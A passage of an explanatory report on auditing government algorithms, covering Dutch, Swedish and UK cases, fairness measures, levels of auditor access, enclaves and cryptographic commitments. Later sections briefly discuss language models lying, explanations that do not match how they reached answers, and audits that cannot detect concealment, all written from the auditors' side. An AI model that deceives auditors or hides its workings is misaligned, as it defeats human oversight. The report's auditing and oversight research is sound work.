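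EPIC (2025) reviewed 29 reports, mostly from Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Homeland Security's reports often ran to more than 60 pages, and ODNI's to about ten. Both agencies were vague about whether their programs worked. Homeland Security discussed the effectiveness of one investigative tool in two sentences, describing it as helpful in numerous investigations. At least five ODNI reports did not discuss effectiveness at all.

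ODNI also read the definition narrowly. In 2016 and 2017 it described a research program that looked for changes in communications before events such as terrorist attacks, but said the program was not data mining because it did not identify individuals. EPIC objected that the act contains no such requirement. The objection is reasonable, but the act's reference to activity "on the part of any individual or individuals" gives ODNI some support.

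Homeland Security's reports have become irregular. The department missed its 2020 report, then combined 2020 and 2021 in a document dated August 2022. It published that document a year later, two months after EPIC filed a public records request (EPIC, 2024). EPIC checked again in October 2025 and found nothing newer.

ODNI still reports, but late. It merged its reports for 2021, 2022 and 2023 into one that listed no new reportable activities. ODNI's *2024 Data Mining Report* (January 2026) states that the office does no data mining as the act defines it. The report nevertheless describes how the National Counterterrorism Center responds to general warnings of an attack. Analysts narrow down large datasets using what they know about the travel, communications and other habits of the groups involved, then look for matches with terrorism records. This resembles a pattern-based search, and the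 report itself mentions rules for "pattern-based assessment." ODNI can argue that the act excludes these searches because the analysts start from a known group. Nobody outside the government can check that argument without knowing how specific the group is.

Other agencies have disclosed even less. The US Department of Justice (2014) took more than three years to give a final answer to a researcher's request for its latest report. The FBI told EPIC that it had found no reports, and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) would neither confirm nor deny having any. These answers do not prove that either agency broke the law. Either may have considered its programs exempt, or the DEA may have reported to Congress in secret.

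The act sets no penalty for a late, inadequate or missing report. EPIC wants Congress to add a way to enforce the reporting requirement, such as withholding money from data-mining programs that agencies do not report on adequately. It also wants the act to cover subject-based searches that intrude on privacy without enough evidence for a warrant. EPIC concedes that Congress had a reason to exclude subject-based searches, since reporting every individual investigation would be a heavy burden and could expose police work. An easier change would be to make agencies announce publicly when they have sent Congress a secret annex and describe in general terms the programs it covers. Homeland Security and the CIA have already made such announcements.

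## Audits of machine-learning models used by governments

The false debts in Australia and Michigan came from a simple division, which anyone who saw the rule could have checked against the law. A model trained on past cases has no such written rule to check, but an auditor can still find out how the agency built it, which data it was trained on, whom it flags and how often it is wrong. European audit offices published a method for this in 2020. Since then, auditors, journalists and testing laboratories have examined a small number of the models that governments use.

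### The audit offices' guide

The national audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom wrote *Auditing machine learning algorithms* together. Germany's office, in Bundesrechnungshof's *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, calls it the first internationally agreed guide to such audits. It comes with a tool that generates questionnaires for an audit. The method covers six kinds of evidence:

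- **Documents.** Auditors ask what the agency wanted the model to achieve, who is responsible for it, and who will maintain it once outside consultants have left.
- **Data.** They check where the training records came from, whether some groups are missing or over-represented, and whether the agency used more personal data than it needed.
- **Code.** If the agency has kept its code, data and settings, an auditor can retrain the model and see whether the same model comes out.
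- **Performance.** Auditors measure errors on records the model has not seen, and may train other models for comparison. If a simple model does almost as well, the agency has little reason to use one that nobody can explain.
- **Fairness.** They compare error rates between groups, such as men and women.
- **Operation.** They find out who can change the model, what staff do with its results, and whether anyone would notice if its accuracy declined.

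The rule about unseen records matters because a model can memorise its training cases, classifying almost all of them correctly but doing poorly on new ones. If an agency reports only the accuracy on training cases, such a model will look much better than it is.

Audit offices' guidance differs slightly on how much expertise these audits require. In *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, Jan Roar Beckstrom of the Norwegian audit office writes that auditors do not necessarily need highly specialised knowledge, because much of the work resembles the audit of any project. Britain's National Audit Office, in *How to audit artificial intelligence models*, expects auditors to understand common coding languages and to use suitable software. The expertise needed depends on the part of the audit. Any experienced auditor can discover that a project had no clear goal, but retraining a model takes a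 data scientist. In EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), audit offices in 12 countries compared their governments' preparations for AI, and every country reported a shortage of AI experts.

The British office also lists common problems. Developers often focus on one numerical score and neglect fairness and legal compliance. The officials who will use the model may not explain their needs to the developers. Agencies that lack their own experts may accept a supplier's model without knowing how to maintain it.

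An audit of this kind depends on good records and on people who can explain them. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, applied a similar but separate catalogue to a publicly available system that recognises emotions in faces. The system had thorough documentation but no longer had a development team, which limited what they could establish. They found the catalogue useful for organising the work but slow and cumbersome.

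### Nine Dutch algorithms

Two cases gave the Netherlands particular reason to examine its government's models closely. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that SyRI, a system that combined government records to find likely benefit fraudsters, breached European human rights law. The government had not disclosed how the system's risk model worked. From 2013 to July 2020, the tax authority's benefits department also used a risk model to choose benefit applications for manual checks. The Dutch data protection authority found the model's use of nationality discriminatory.

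The Netherlands Court of Audit, the national audit office, published a framework for auditing algorithms in 2021 and then applied it to nine algorithms in use. Its report, *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), states that three of the nine met all the basic requirements.

The audit office's full report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022), groups the requirements under four headings: governance, model and data, privacy, and IT management. Ethical questions are part of all four. Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen report in *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government* that auditors read the agency's documents, interview staff and rate each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective. The auditors then judge how much risk remains. An ineffective safeguard normally means high risk, but other measures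 can lower the rating. An algorithm fails if a high risk remains on even one important point.

| Task | Type of algorithm | Result and main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Matching traffic fines to vehicle owners | Data exchange | Met the requirements |
| Alerting municipalities to possible errors in welfare payments | Data exchange | Met the requirements |
| Assessing medical fitness to drive | Decision tree | Met the requirements |
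| Assessing housing benefit applications | Decision tree | Failed on IT management |
| Assessing state pension applications | Decision tree | Failed on IT management |
| Assessing applications for pandemic business support | Risk classification | Failed on IT management |
| Finding earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Search function | Failed on several points, including control of the supplier |
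| Checking the quality of passport photos | Image recognition | Failed on several points, including control of the supplier |
| Forecasting where and when crime will occur | Learned model | Failed on several points, including checks for bias |

The most common failure, found at six of the nine organisations, was being unable to show that only the right staff could access or change the algorithm and its data. The auditors had found similar weaknesses in government IT for years. Several organisations also assumed that an algorithm was working properly because it produced no error messages, although software can drop people from a calculation without warning.

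The two technically complex systems both failed the audit. An outside supplier developed and ran the passport-photo software, and the agency that used it did not know which features of a photo the software considered, so it could not tell whether photos of people of some nationalities were rejected more often. The agency replied that neither citizens nor the offices that issue passports had complained (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022). This is weak evidence, because someone whose photo is rejected sees only one result and has no reason to suspect a pattern.

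The Crime Anticipation System, a model used by the Dutch police, learned from historical crime data. As with Chicago's list of people at risk of gun violence, past policing could distort the data, because officers record more crime in neighbourhoods they patrol more. The police had not checked for this bias or assessed the effects on privacy. They had also collected data on nationality, although the model did not use it.

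The auditors chose algorithms that seemed risky, so these results do not give a failure rate for Dutch government algorithms. They are also weak evidence about machine learning, since most of the nine algorithms followed rules that people had written. Secrecy was not the main obstacle for auditors with legal powers, who could inspect the models and explain in outline how most of them worked. In the passport photo case, the agency itself had lost that ability by signing a contract without clear terms about the algorithm.

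The state secretary for digitisation asked the ministries' own IT and privacy officers whether the six algorithms could stay in use during repairs, and accepted their assurance that they could. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) calls the replies from the police and the migration department particularly worrying. The audit office could publish its criticism and follow up, but it could not switch off the algorithms. It also warned that switching off an algorithm leaves staff with more to check by hand, so they may miss misuse.

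The office has audited algorithms every year since. Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen write that agencies have greatly improved their privacy documents as a result, although one small team was still working through more than 50 overdue assessments. In 2024, however, the office counted at least 120 AI systems in government, and *Government organizations use at least 120 AI systems* (NL Times, 2024) reports that agencies had paid little or no attention to the risks of almost half of them.

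### Measuring fairness

The Dutch auditors recommended comparing an algorithm's results for different groups. To do that, an auditor first has to decide which results should be equal. Suppose that a welfare model checks two groups of 10,000 people, and that 5 per cent of each group commits fraud. The model catches 80 per cent of the fraud in both groups, but wrongly flags 4 per cent of honest people in group A and 10 per cent in group B:

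| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who commit fraud | 500 | 500 |
| Fraud cases caught | 400 | 400 |
| Honest people | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Honest people wrongly flagged | 380 | 950 |
| Total flagged | 780 | 1,350 |
| Precision | 51% | 30% |

Researchers have proposed many measures of fairness, and this model meets only one of the four most common:

- *Equal opportunity* requires the model to catch the same share of fraud in each group. The model meets this, at 80 per cent.
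- *Equalised odds* also requires it to flag the same share of honest people. The model fails, because an honest person in group B is two and a half times as likely to be flagged.
- *Predictive parity* requires equal precision. The model fails, at 51 and 30 per cent.
- *Statistical parity* requires it to flag the same share of each group. The model fails, at 7.8 and 13.5 per cent.

In this example, better data on group B could in principle allow the model to meet all four measures, because both groups commit fraud at the same rate. The model would need to wrongly flag only 4 per cent of honest people in group B. The agency could also raise the threshold for group B, but the model would then miss more fraud there and no longer meet the first measure. Using different thresholds for different groups may also be illegal.

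The measures conflict when the groups commit fraud at different rates. Suppose 10 per cent of group B commit fraud and the model now has the same error rates in both groups, catching 80 per cent of fraudsters and wrongly flagging 4 per cent of honest people. In group B it catches 800 of 1,000 fraudsters and wrongly flags 360 of 9,000 honest people, so its precision is 69 per cent, compared with 51 per cent in group A. To bring group B's precision down to 51 per cent while still catching 800 fraudsters, the model would have to wrongly flag about 760 honest people, or 8.4 per cent of them, and its error rates would no longer be equal across the groups.

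The general reason appears when the earlier formula for precision is rearranged, with *b* as the base rate of fraud, *h* as the share of it caught and *f* as the share of honest people wrongly flagged:

*f* = *h* × [*b* ÷ (1 − *b*)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision]

If *h* and precision are the same in two groups but *b* is different, *f* must be different too. The main exception is a model that makes no mistakes. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2017 in work on tools that predict reoffending, and other researchers proved a related one at about the same time. An agency therefore has to choose which kind of inequality matters most. For a fraud model, there is a good case for prioritizing inequality in the share of honest people wrongly flagged, since they are investigated through no fault of their own.

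All these calculations assume that the auditor knows who committed fraud. An agency that investigates only the people its model flags will never learn how much fraud the model misses, or whether groups differ in how much they commit. It also needs to investigate some people at random. *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024), from the Dutch data protection authority, recommends random sampling to reduce the risks of systems that profile people.

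### Rotterdam and Amsterdam

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to decide which of about 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The city's auditor, the Rotterdam Court of Audit, warned in 2021 that inputs such as gender and residential area could make the model unethical, according to Compact, a Dutch magazine about technology and auditing. The city suspended the model that year. The Dutch interior minister later declined to order a national investigation, partly because municipalities were responsible for their own algorithms. Yet the data protection authority reported in 2024 that only a few local audit bodies looked at AI, and only occasionally.

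Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, went further than the auditors. It requested documents from Rotterdam under freedom of information law and received the model and its code. The city also accidentally released the training data. With all three, the reporters could run the model, varying one characteristic of an imaginary person at a time to see how the score changed. They published the results with *WIRED* magazine in March 2023.

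The model tended to give higher scores to women, parents, young people and people who spoke little Dutch. Outside experts who saw the results thought it ranked people only slightly better than chance. The training data, which came from about 12,700 earlier investigations, helped explain why. Many of those investigations had not begun at random, and the data included few young people and counted honest mistakes as fraud. Some inputs were caseworkers' comments on matters such as a person's appearance, but the software recorded only whether a comment existed. A compliment and a complaint therefore had the same effect on the score, which the list of inputs alone would not have revealed.

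Amsterdam wanted to avoid these faults with Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for closer investigation. The model did not use gender, nationality or age, nor did it use postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The city consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients and their advocates, which opposed the project. It also let Lighthouse Reports and its partners, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*, study the model and its results.

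| | Rotterdam | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the model assessed | Current recipients | New applicants |
| Training data | About 12,700 past investigations | About 3,400 past investigations |
| Inputs | 315, including gender, age and language | 15, without gender, age or nationality |
| Type of model | 500 decision trees that together produce a score | A model that adds up a visible contribution from each input |
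| When outsiders examined it in detail | After years of use | During and after development |
| Outcome | Suspended in 2021 | Dropped after a pilot in 2023 |

The first version wrongly flagged people who were not Dutch citizens more often than people who were, even though it did not use nationality as an input, presumably because other inputs carried some of the same information. The developers then reweighted the cases in the training data until the difference almost disappeared in tests. In 2023 the city tried the new version on about 1,600 real applications over three months. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It also selected applications no better than caseworkers did and would not have reduced the number of investigations. The city dropped it after spending roughly €500,000.

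Reweighting had corrected a pattern in old cases, but the new applicants did not follow that pattern. The pilot was small, so its figures for individual groups are imprecise, and a larger trial might have shown a smaller or different bias. But the city could decide without precise figures because the model had no clear benefit to weigh against the risk.

Some people involved in the project regretted the decision because caseworkers are biased too. Their concern is reasonable, since auditors can measure a model's errors on thousands of cases but cannot do this with a caseworker. Amsterdam would need to monitor its caseworkers' decisions by group to know whether applicants are better off without Smart Check. Even so, Amsterdam found the problem in a three-month trial, whereas Rotterdam used its model for about four years.

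### Sweden's social insurance model

Three outside bodies, with different access to the model, examined a machine-learning model used by the Swedish Social Insurance Agency. Since 2013 the agency had used it to choose which claims to investigate for a benefit paid to parents who stay home with a sick child. The people selected could face delays and intrusive questions, and did not know that a model had chosen them.

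The Inspectorate for Social Insurance, a government body that reviews the agency, could obtain records about individual claimants. In 2018 it concluded that the model did not treat people equally. The agency rejected this conclusion and continued to use the model.

Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked the agency for details of the model for about three years. The agency refused most of their requests, arguing that people could use the information to cheat. The reporters instead obtained figures from the inspectorate on about 6,000 people whom the agency had investigated in 2017. The agency had chosen about 1,000 of them at random, so the reporters could estimate how common errors were among all claimants and compare this with the people the model selected. In November 2024 they reported that the model wrongly flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, people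 on low incomes and people without a university degree more often than others.

The journalists could therefore measure bias without seeing the model, but they could not tell which inputs caused it, and their data were seven years old. The agency maintained that the system was lawful. The Swedish data protection authority had the strongest powers of the three, because it could demand an explanation of the processing and order the agency to stop. It opened an inquiry years after another body first found the problem, and the agency reportedly stopped using the model during that inquiry.

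### Police face recognition

Face-recognition software is easier to test than a fraud model because testers know the right answer, which is whether two photographs show the same person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested commercial software for more than two decades. Developers submit their programs voluntarily, and NIST runs them on photographs the developers have never seen, without needing to know how the programs work internally.

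In 2019 NIST published tests of 189 face-recognition algorithms on 18 million photographs of 8.5 million people. When comparing two photographs, many algorithms wrongly declared a match 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. Several algorithms developed in China did not have this problem with East Asian faces, which suggests that the training photographs mattered. The most accurate algorithms for searching a large database showed little or no difference between groups. NIST continues to test new versions and publishes the differences between groups for each, so a police force can compare products before buying one.

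NIST tests the software that developers submit, but a police force may use an older version, poorer photographs or a different threshold. Britain's National Physical Laboratory therefore tested systems as the police used them. For a 2023 report, about 400 volunteers walked past live cameras of the kind London's Metropolitan Police uses to look for wanted people. At the recommended threshold of 0.6, the system recognised 89 per cent of those on the watch list. With a list of 10,000 faces, it wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000. Differences between ethnic groups were not statistically significant at that threshold, but at lower ones the system wrongly flagged Black people more often.

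Even this low error rate can produce as many false alerts as correct ones. If 60,000 people walk past and ten of them are on the list, the system will find about nine and wrongly flag about ten others.

The NPL found a much larger problem in a different system, which police use to search a national database for an unknown suspect's face. The Home Office published the results in December 2025. Among people who were not in the database, searches at one setting wrongly returned a match for 0.04 per cent of white people, 4.0 per cent of Asian people and 5.5 per cent of Black people. The figure for Black women was 9.9 per cent.

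Police leaders had learned of the bias in 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, which reduced the bias. According to documents reported by the *Guardian*, the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained about losing leads, and police leaders reversed the order after about a month. The Home Office said in December 2025 that it had bought a new algorithm, which had shown no significant bias in independent tests and would undergo further trials in 2026.

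The NPL's work was technically sound but had little immediate effect. The NPL measured the bias, but the police chose the threshold, and the public did not learn of that choice for more than a year. The police also relied on a common safeguard, having a trained officer examine every possible match before anyone acted on it.

### Whether human decision-makers reduce the need for audits

Many laws require people to oversee government algorithms as a safeguard. In a 2021 paper on the flaws of such rules, the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green surveyed 41 of these policies and found three main approaches. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine. Others let a machine advise if an official makes the final decision. A third group requires the official's involvement to be "meaningful"; for example, the official must understand the system and be able to overrule it.

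Relying on officials has some merit. They may know facts that are missing from the data, such as an employer's mistake, and they can listen to the person affected. Michigan later overturned a much smaller share of the fraud findings that involved staff than of those the software made alone. The Dutch program for pandemic business support used officials sensibly. Its algorithm could approve a low-risk application by itself, but only an official could refuse one, so the algorithm's own mistakes could cost the state money but could not deny a business its support.

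Green argues that experiments do not support the confidence that most policies place in officials. People often defer to a computer's advice when it is wrong. When they overrule it, they often overrule good advice, and their corrections can introduce biases. Requiring "meaningful" involvement does not solve this, because an official can have the training, time and authority to disagree and still be unable to tell which predictions are wrong.

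The earlier fairness example shows another limit. If officials reviewed every flag and cleared half of the honest people flagged, they would still wrongly pursue 190 people in group A and 475 in group B. That would halve the number of mistakes, but an honest person in group B would still be two and a half times as likely to be pursued as one in group A. Officials who handle one case at a time also see only the people the model flagged, so they cannot calculate what share of all honest people it flags or notice that the share is higher in one group.

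A recent example of human review whose value is unknown comes from the Dutch police, whose iTrechter system compares data from number-plate cameras with profiles of criminal behaviour. People build the profiles, so iTrechter is not a learned model, but officers use its results much as they would use a model's. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, an audit published in May 2026, tested the system against 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them well or partly. A prosecutor had to approve each profile, profiles expired after a year at most, and officers needed more than a single match before they could use their powers.

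But the highway team that the auditors studied did not record the outcomes of its matches, so it could not tell how many matches officers had followed up or how many of those had produced anything. The police had also never carried out the privacy assessment that the law required, and their approval form had no question about indirect discrimination. Experienced officers and a prosecutor were involved throughout, but only an outside audit identified these gaps.

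The involvement of judges does not guarantee that a model's errors will be caught. DutchNews.nl (2026) reported in February errors in the algorithms that the Dutch probation service uses to estimate the risk of reoffending. An official could not rule out that some people had left prison too early or received longer sentences as a result, though she thought it very unlikely. Researchers had warned the justice ministry in 2020 that one of the algorithms used postcodes, which could lead indirectly to ethnic profiling.

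Auditors therefore need to examine the human review too, measuring how often officials overrule the algorithm, whether they are right to do so, and whether they treat groups differently when they do. An agency could also mix cases with known answers into the officials' ordinary work and record how many of the algorithm's mistakes they catch. Airports already test their baggage screeners this way, by projecting images of fake weapons onto the X-ray screen.

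## What machine learning changes for an auditor

An auditor can read a hand-written rule, know what it is for, check that the tested version is the one in use, and usually expect it to treat new cases as it treated old ones. Each of these is less certain with machine learning.

### A rule nobody wrote

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey et al., 2016) points out that a learned system's source code shows how the system learned, but not the rule it learned. The same code would produce a different fraud model if it were trained on different past cases. Sometimes no human can explain the resulting rule.

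When auditors can't read a model, they can study what it does by varying its inputs, as reporters did in Rotterdam, or by retraining it. They can also ask why the agency needed a model that nobody can read, since Kroll and colleagues treat that choice as a design decision like any other. How much auditors can learn depends on what the operator lets them see.

### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access, one of which can accompany any of the others.

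| Access | What the auditor gets | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's outputs for any input | That a failure exists, and how results differ between groups on the tested cases | What untested inputs would do, and why failures happen |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible word | The same, with more precise measurements and a faster search for failures | Most of the model's workings |
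| White-box | All parameters and internal activity, and the ability to train the model further | What information the model holds, and whether more training brings back abilities the developer tried to remove | Where a flaw came from, and whether the developer knew |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, documents, internal test results and help from staff | The source of a flaw, and how the developer responded to it | How the model behaves, unless the auditor can also test it |

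One argument against relying on black-box access is that nobody can try every combination of inputs. An auditor could run all of the roughly one million combinations for a model with 20 yes-or-no inputs, but each additional input doubles the number. Rotterdam's welfare model had 315 inputs. Even if each had only two possible values, the combinations would outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. Auditors therefore have to guess which inputs matter. A single bad output proves that a failure exists, but good outputs on the cases they tested do not rule out failures in the rest.

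Black-box access also hides the system's parts. If a chatbot gives a harmless answer, the auditor cannot tell whether the model produced it or a separate filter blocked something worse. Asking the chatbot for its reasons does not solve this, because language models' explanations often do not match how they reached their answers.

White-box access lets an auditor test a model's internal activity as well as its outputs. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot adjusts its answers to a user's politics. From outputs alone, the auditor can only report that it did not do so in the conversations tested. With white-box access, the auditor can train a simple classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the classifier does no better than chance, that is stronger evidence that politics does not affect the answers. The auditor can also calculate which small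 changes to an input would change the output most, and use this to search for failures.

Google took the opposite view when it lobbied the European Union on the AI Act in 2021. It argued that there would always be better ways to check an AI system, such as testing inputs and outputs, than direct access to source code. Source code does reveal little about a learned rule, but white-box access also covers the model's fitted numbers and internal activity.

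*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access. Such access gives concrete evidence about the particular system, and the same test works on any type of model. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues, who accept that black-box tests are useful but want deeper access when more is at stake.

### What deeper access adds

Until recently this debate relied mostly on examples. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured the effect of access by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each network's size, how much of a model it could access and how many queries it could make.

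Two of the three tasks use a score called AUROC. For lie detection, this is the chance that the auditor rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Models audited | Effect of deeper access | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Cut the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for larger auditors |
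| Detect that a reported response is not the model's real one | 1,500 small classifiers | Raised AUROC from 0.50, with gains from several layers of the model | Little gain beyond about 100 queries per model |
| Detect lies by a language model | Four large language models | One internal layer raised AUROC by 0.13, and deeper layers added little | Raised AUROC by 0.17 without internal access and 0.06 with it |

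Data mattered more for the fairness task because the gap depends only on outputs, so the main difficulty is collecting enough of them. An agency that wants outsiders to check a welfare model for bias should therefore first give them plenty of cases. Internal access matters more when the auditor doubts the operator's reports.

In detecting lies, more conversations and internal access could partly replace each other. The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no internal access, 0.92 with 100 conversations and access to one internal layer, and 0.98 with both the larger sample and internal access. But the artificial auditors did much worse on kinds of lies they had not trained on. Even with full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In some of these tests, more access made the result worse, perhaps because the auditors had learned details specific to the original lies.

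The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs and were trained on artificial data, so the exact figures will not apply to a government's model. But the experiment undermines any general claim that auditors always, or never, need to see inside a model.

Time also limits an audit. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat time as a form of access, separate from access to the model and to information about it. They note that two outside evaluators had less than a week to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. With more time, evaluators can repeat tests, fix faulty ones and design new ones for the model.

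Readers of an audit need to know what access it relied on. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. At the lowest level, a team works for a few weeks, accepts most of the company's statements and cannot detect deliberate concealment. At the next, auditors spend months gathering their own evidence. The two highest levels would involve continuous monitoring, and the top one could rule out serious deception, but neither was feasible as of January 2026.

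### Secrets on both sides

Developers resist deeper access mainly because they fear leaks. Anyone who copies a model's parameters has the product itself and may be able to remove its safeguards. Even partial access can reveal trade secrets, and researchers have worked out details of a model's design from the probabilities it returned. An evaluator who works for several companies might also carry knowledge from one to another. Government agencies also worry that people would use the details to avoid detection, which was the Swedish social insurance agency's reason for refusing journalists' requests.

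Auditors, like developers, have secrets to protect, including their test questions. If a developer obtains them, later models may learn the answers in training, and a high score will no longer measure ability. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) therefore argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that any arrangement has to protect both sides' secrets.

There are three main technical compromises:

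- In a secure room, auditors work at the developer's premises and can examine the whole model but cannot take it away. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites. It gives auditors the most freedom, but they have to travel.
- Through a supervised interface, auditors send their analyses to the developer's computers and receive results but never the parameters. They can prepare the analyses on a mock model. Nobody has yet designed an interface that allows every useful analysis and still prevents someone from reconstructing the model.
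- A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer, where the processor isolates the work and encrypts the memory so that the machine's owner cannot read it. The developer loads the model, the auditor loads the test, and only the agreed results come out.

Contracts can add penalties for leaks, as they do for financial auditors. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

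Enclaves have advanced the most since 2025. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) had already recommended secure hardware as a way to make developers' claims checkable. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used only public material, including GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined is the non-profit that makes the PySyft software. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test of a commercial model, a version of Gemini Flash Lite, against confidential questions, with partners including Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

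An enclave can also produce a signed record of what ran inside it. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes that auditors put these records in a public registry, so users can check that they are talking to the model that passed the audit. The signature shows which test ran on which model, but the test may still be poor. Enclaves also work better for tests the auditor has prepared in advance than for open-ended exploration, where the auditor uses each result to choose the next question.

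### Proving which version made a decision

An agency can use a cryptographic commitment to keep a model secret and still show that it has not changed the model. *Accountable Algorithms* compares the commitment to a document in a sealed envelope. The agency calculates a short fingerprint from the model's file and a secret random number, and publishes it on a known date. The fingerprint does not reveal the model, and the agency cannot later produce a different model that matches it.

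Suppose a welfare agency flags anyone whose score reaches 10. The score is 3 points for each late form plus 2 for each change of address. The agency writes 3, 2 and 10 in a row, puts a secret number, 58, at the end, and gets 321058. It divides this by 97 and publishes the remainder, 85.

Three months later the agency flags a claimant with two late forms and two changes of address, who scores exactly 10. The claimant suspects that the threshold was 12 and that an official has since lowered it. A court orders the agency to hand over the model and the secret number. The court's expert repeats the division and gets 85, the published remainder, so the model matches the one from three months earlier. The expert then runs the model on the claimant's record and gets the same score. If the threshold had been 12 at the start, the number would have been 321258 and the published remainder would have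 been 91.

Dividing by 97 is too weak for real use because there are only 97 possible remainders, so many models share each one. Real commitments use functions for which nobody knows a practical way to find another model that gives the same result. These commitments are typically 128 or 256 bytes long, even for a very large model.

In this example the court's expert sees the model, but a zero-knowledge proof makes that unnecessary. The agency publishes separate commitments to the model, the claimant's data and the decision, then proves that this model turns this data into this decision. Anyone can check the proof without learning the model or the data. If every decision comes with the same commitment to the model, people can also tell that the agency used one model for everyone.

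In one common type of proof, the agency's computer expresses the model's calculation as a set of polynomials, and the checker tests them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree *d* in one variable agree at no more than *d* points. If the checker picks one of *p* points at random, the chance that a false claim passes is at most *d* ÷ *p*, which is negligible because *p* is enormous.

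The agency can prove some other facts this way, for example that the decision would have been the same if the claimant's recorded sex were different. The method can also cover secret programs. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies it to court-ordered surveillance, where judges, police and companies would publish commitments to their actions and prove, without alerting the target, that they had followed the rules.

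Such a proof does not show that the model is fair, accurate, lawful or useful, or that the claimant's record is correct. Australia could have proved that Robodebt applied the same averaging rule to everyone, and the debts would still have been false. Kim's *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), a reply to the article, argues that bias often comes from broader social processes rather than the code, so technical tools alone cannot prevent discrimination. Kroll and colleagues had already written that consistent rules may still be bad policy, but Kim's objection is a useful warning against treating a proof as evidence that a model is fair.

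Somebody also has to compare the fingerprints to detect a change. *Accountable Algorithms* notes that US election offices have replaced certified voting software with updated, uncertified versions to get bug fixes or new functions. A commitment would have exposed the change, but it could not have stopped it or shown whether the new version was better.

Commitments take little computation, but zero-knowledge proofs for large models are still too slow for everyday use. In *zkComposer*, Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) measured an earlier system that needed 147.7 seconds to prove a 64-token calculation by GPT-2 (a token is a word or part of one). The calculation itself took less than a tenth of a second on the same machine. They split the proof into parts that many processors can work on at once, which made it up to 6.84 times faster. Even with the full gain, the proof in this example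 would take more than 200 times as long as the calculation, and current models are far larger than GPT-2. Agencies could still prove a small sample of decisions, or use small models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) extends the idea to training, so that a developer could prove how it produced a model.

For large models, enclaves are more practical because the computer only has to run the model, without proving every step. Users then have to trust the chip's maker.

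### When the model or the world changes

If the operator publishes no commitment, outsiders can still look for signs of a change by sending the model the same questions at intervals and comparing the answers, as *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) does for AI coding tools. *KBF* (2026) uses factual questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where different models tend to give different answers. It examined 28 services that resell access to well-known models and found that 7 gave answers inconsistent with the model they advertised.

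Such a mismatch justifies an investigation but does not prove fraud. An honest provider may run the right model with different settings, and *API-TAIL* (2026) warns that a simple comparison can mistake this for a different model. An agency that rents a model through a supplier should therefore agree on permitted settings in advance and repeat the comparison after every update.

Frequent updates also make audits go out of date sooner. Brundage and colleagues write that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors list the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse when those conditions change. Auditors would review matters that change slowly, such as management, once or twice a year, examine new releases and incidents as they happen, and use software to monitor the model's behaviour continuously. As the Europol case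 showed, someone also has to decide which updates need fresh approval. Some systems adjust their rule after every decision, so any description of the rule is out of date by the next case.

Results can get worse even if nobody touches the model. Take the fairness example again, where the model caught 80 per cent of the fraud in group A, wrongly flagged 4 per cent of honest people and had a precision of 51 per cent. If fraud in that group falls from 5 to 2 per cent, the formula for precision gives:

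(0.8 × 0.02) ÷ (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.04 × 0.98) = 0.29

Most of the people the model flags are now honest, although its error rates haven't changed. Those rates can change too, for example if a new benefit attracts different applicants or people learn what triggers a check. Amsterdam's correction for bias in old cases failed on new applicants.

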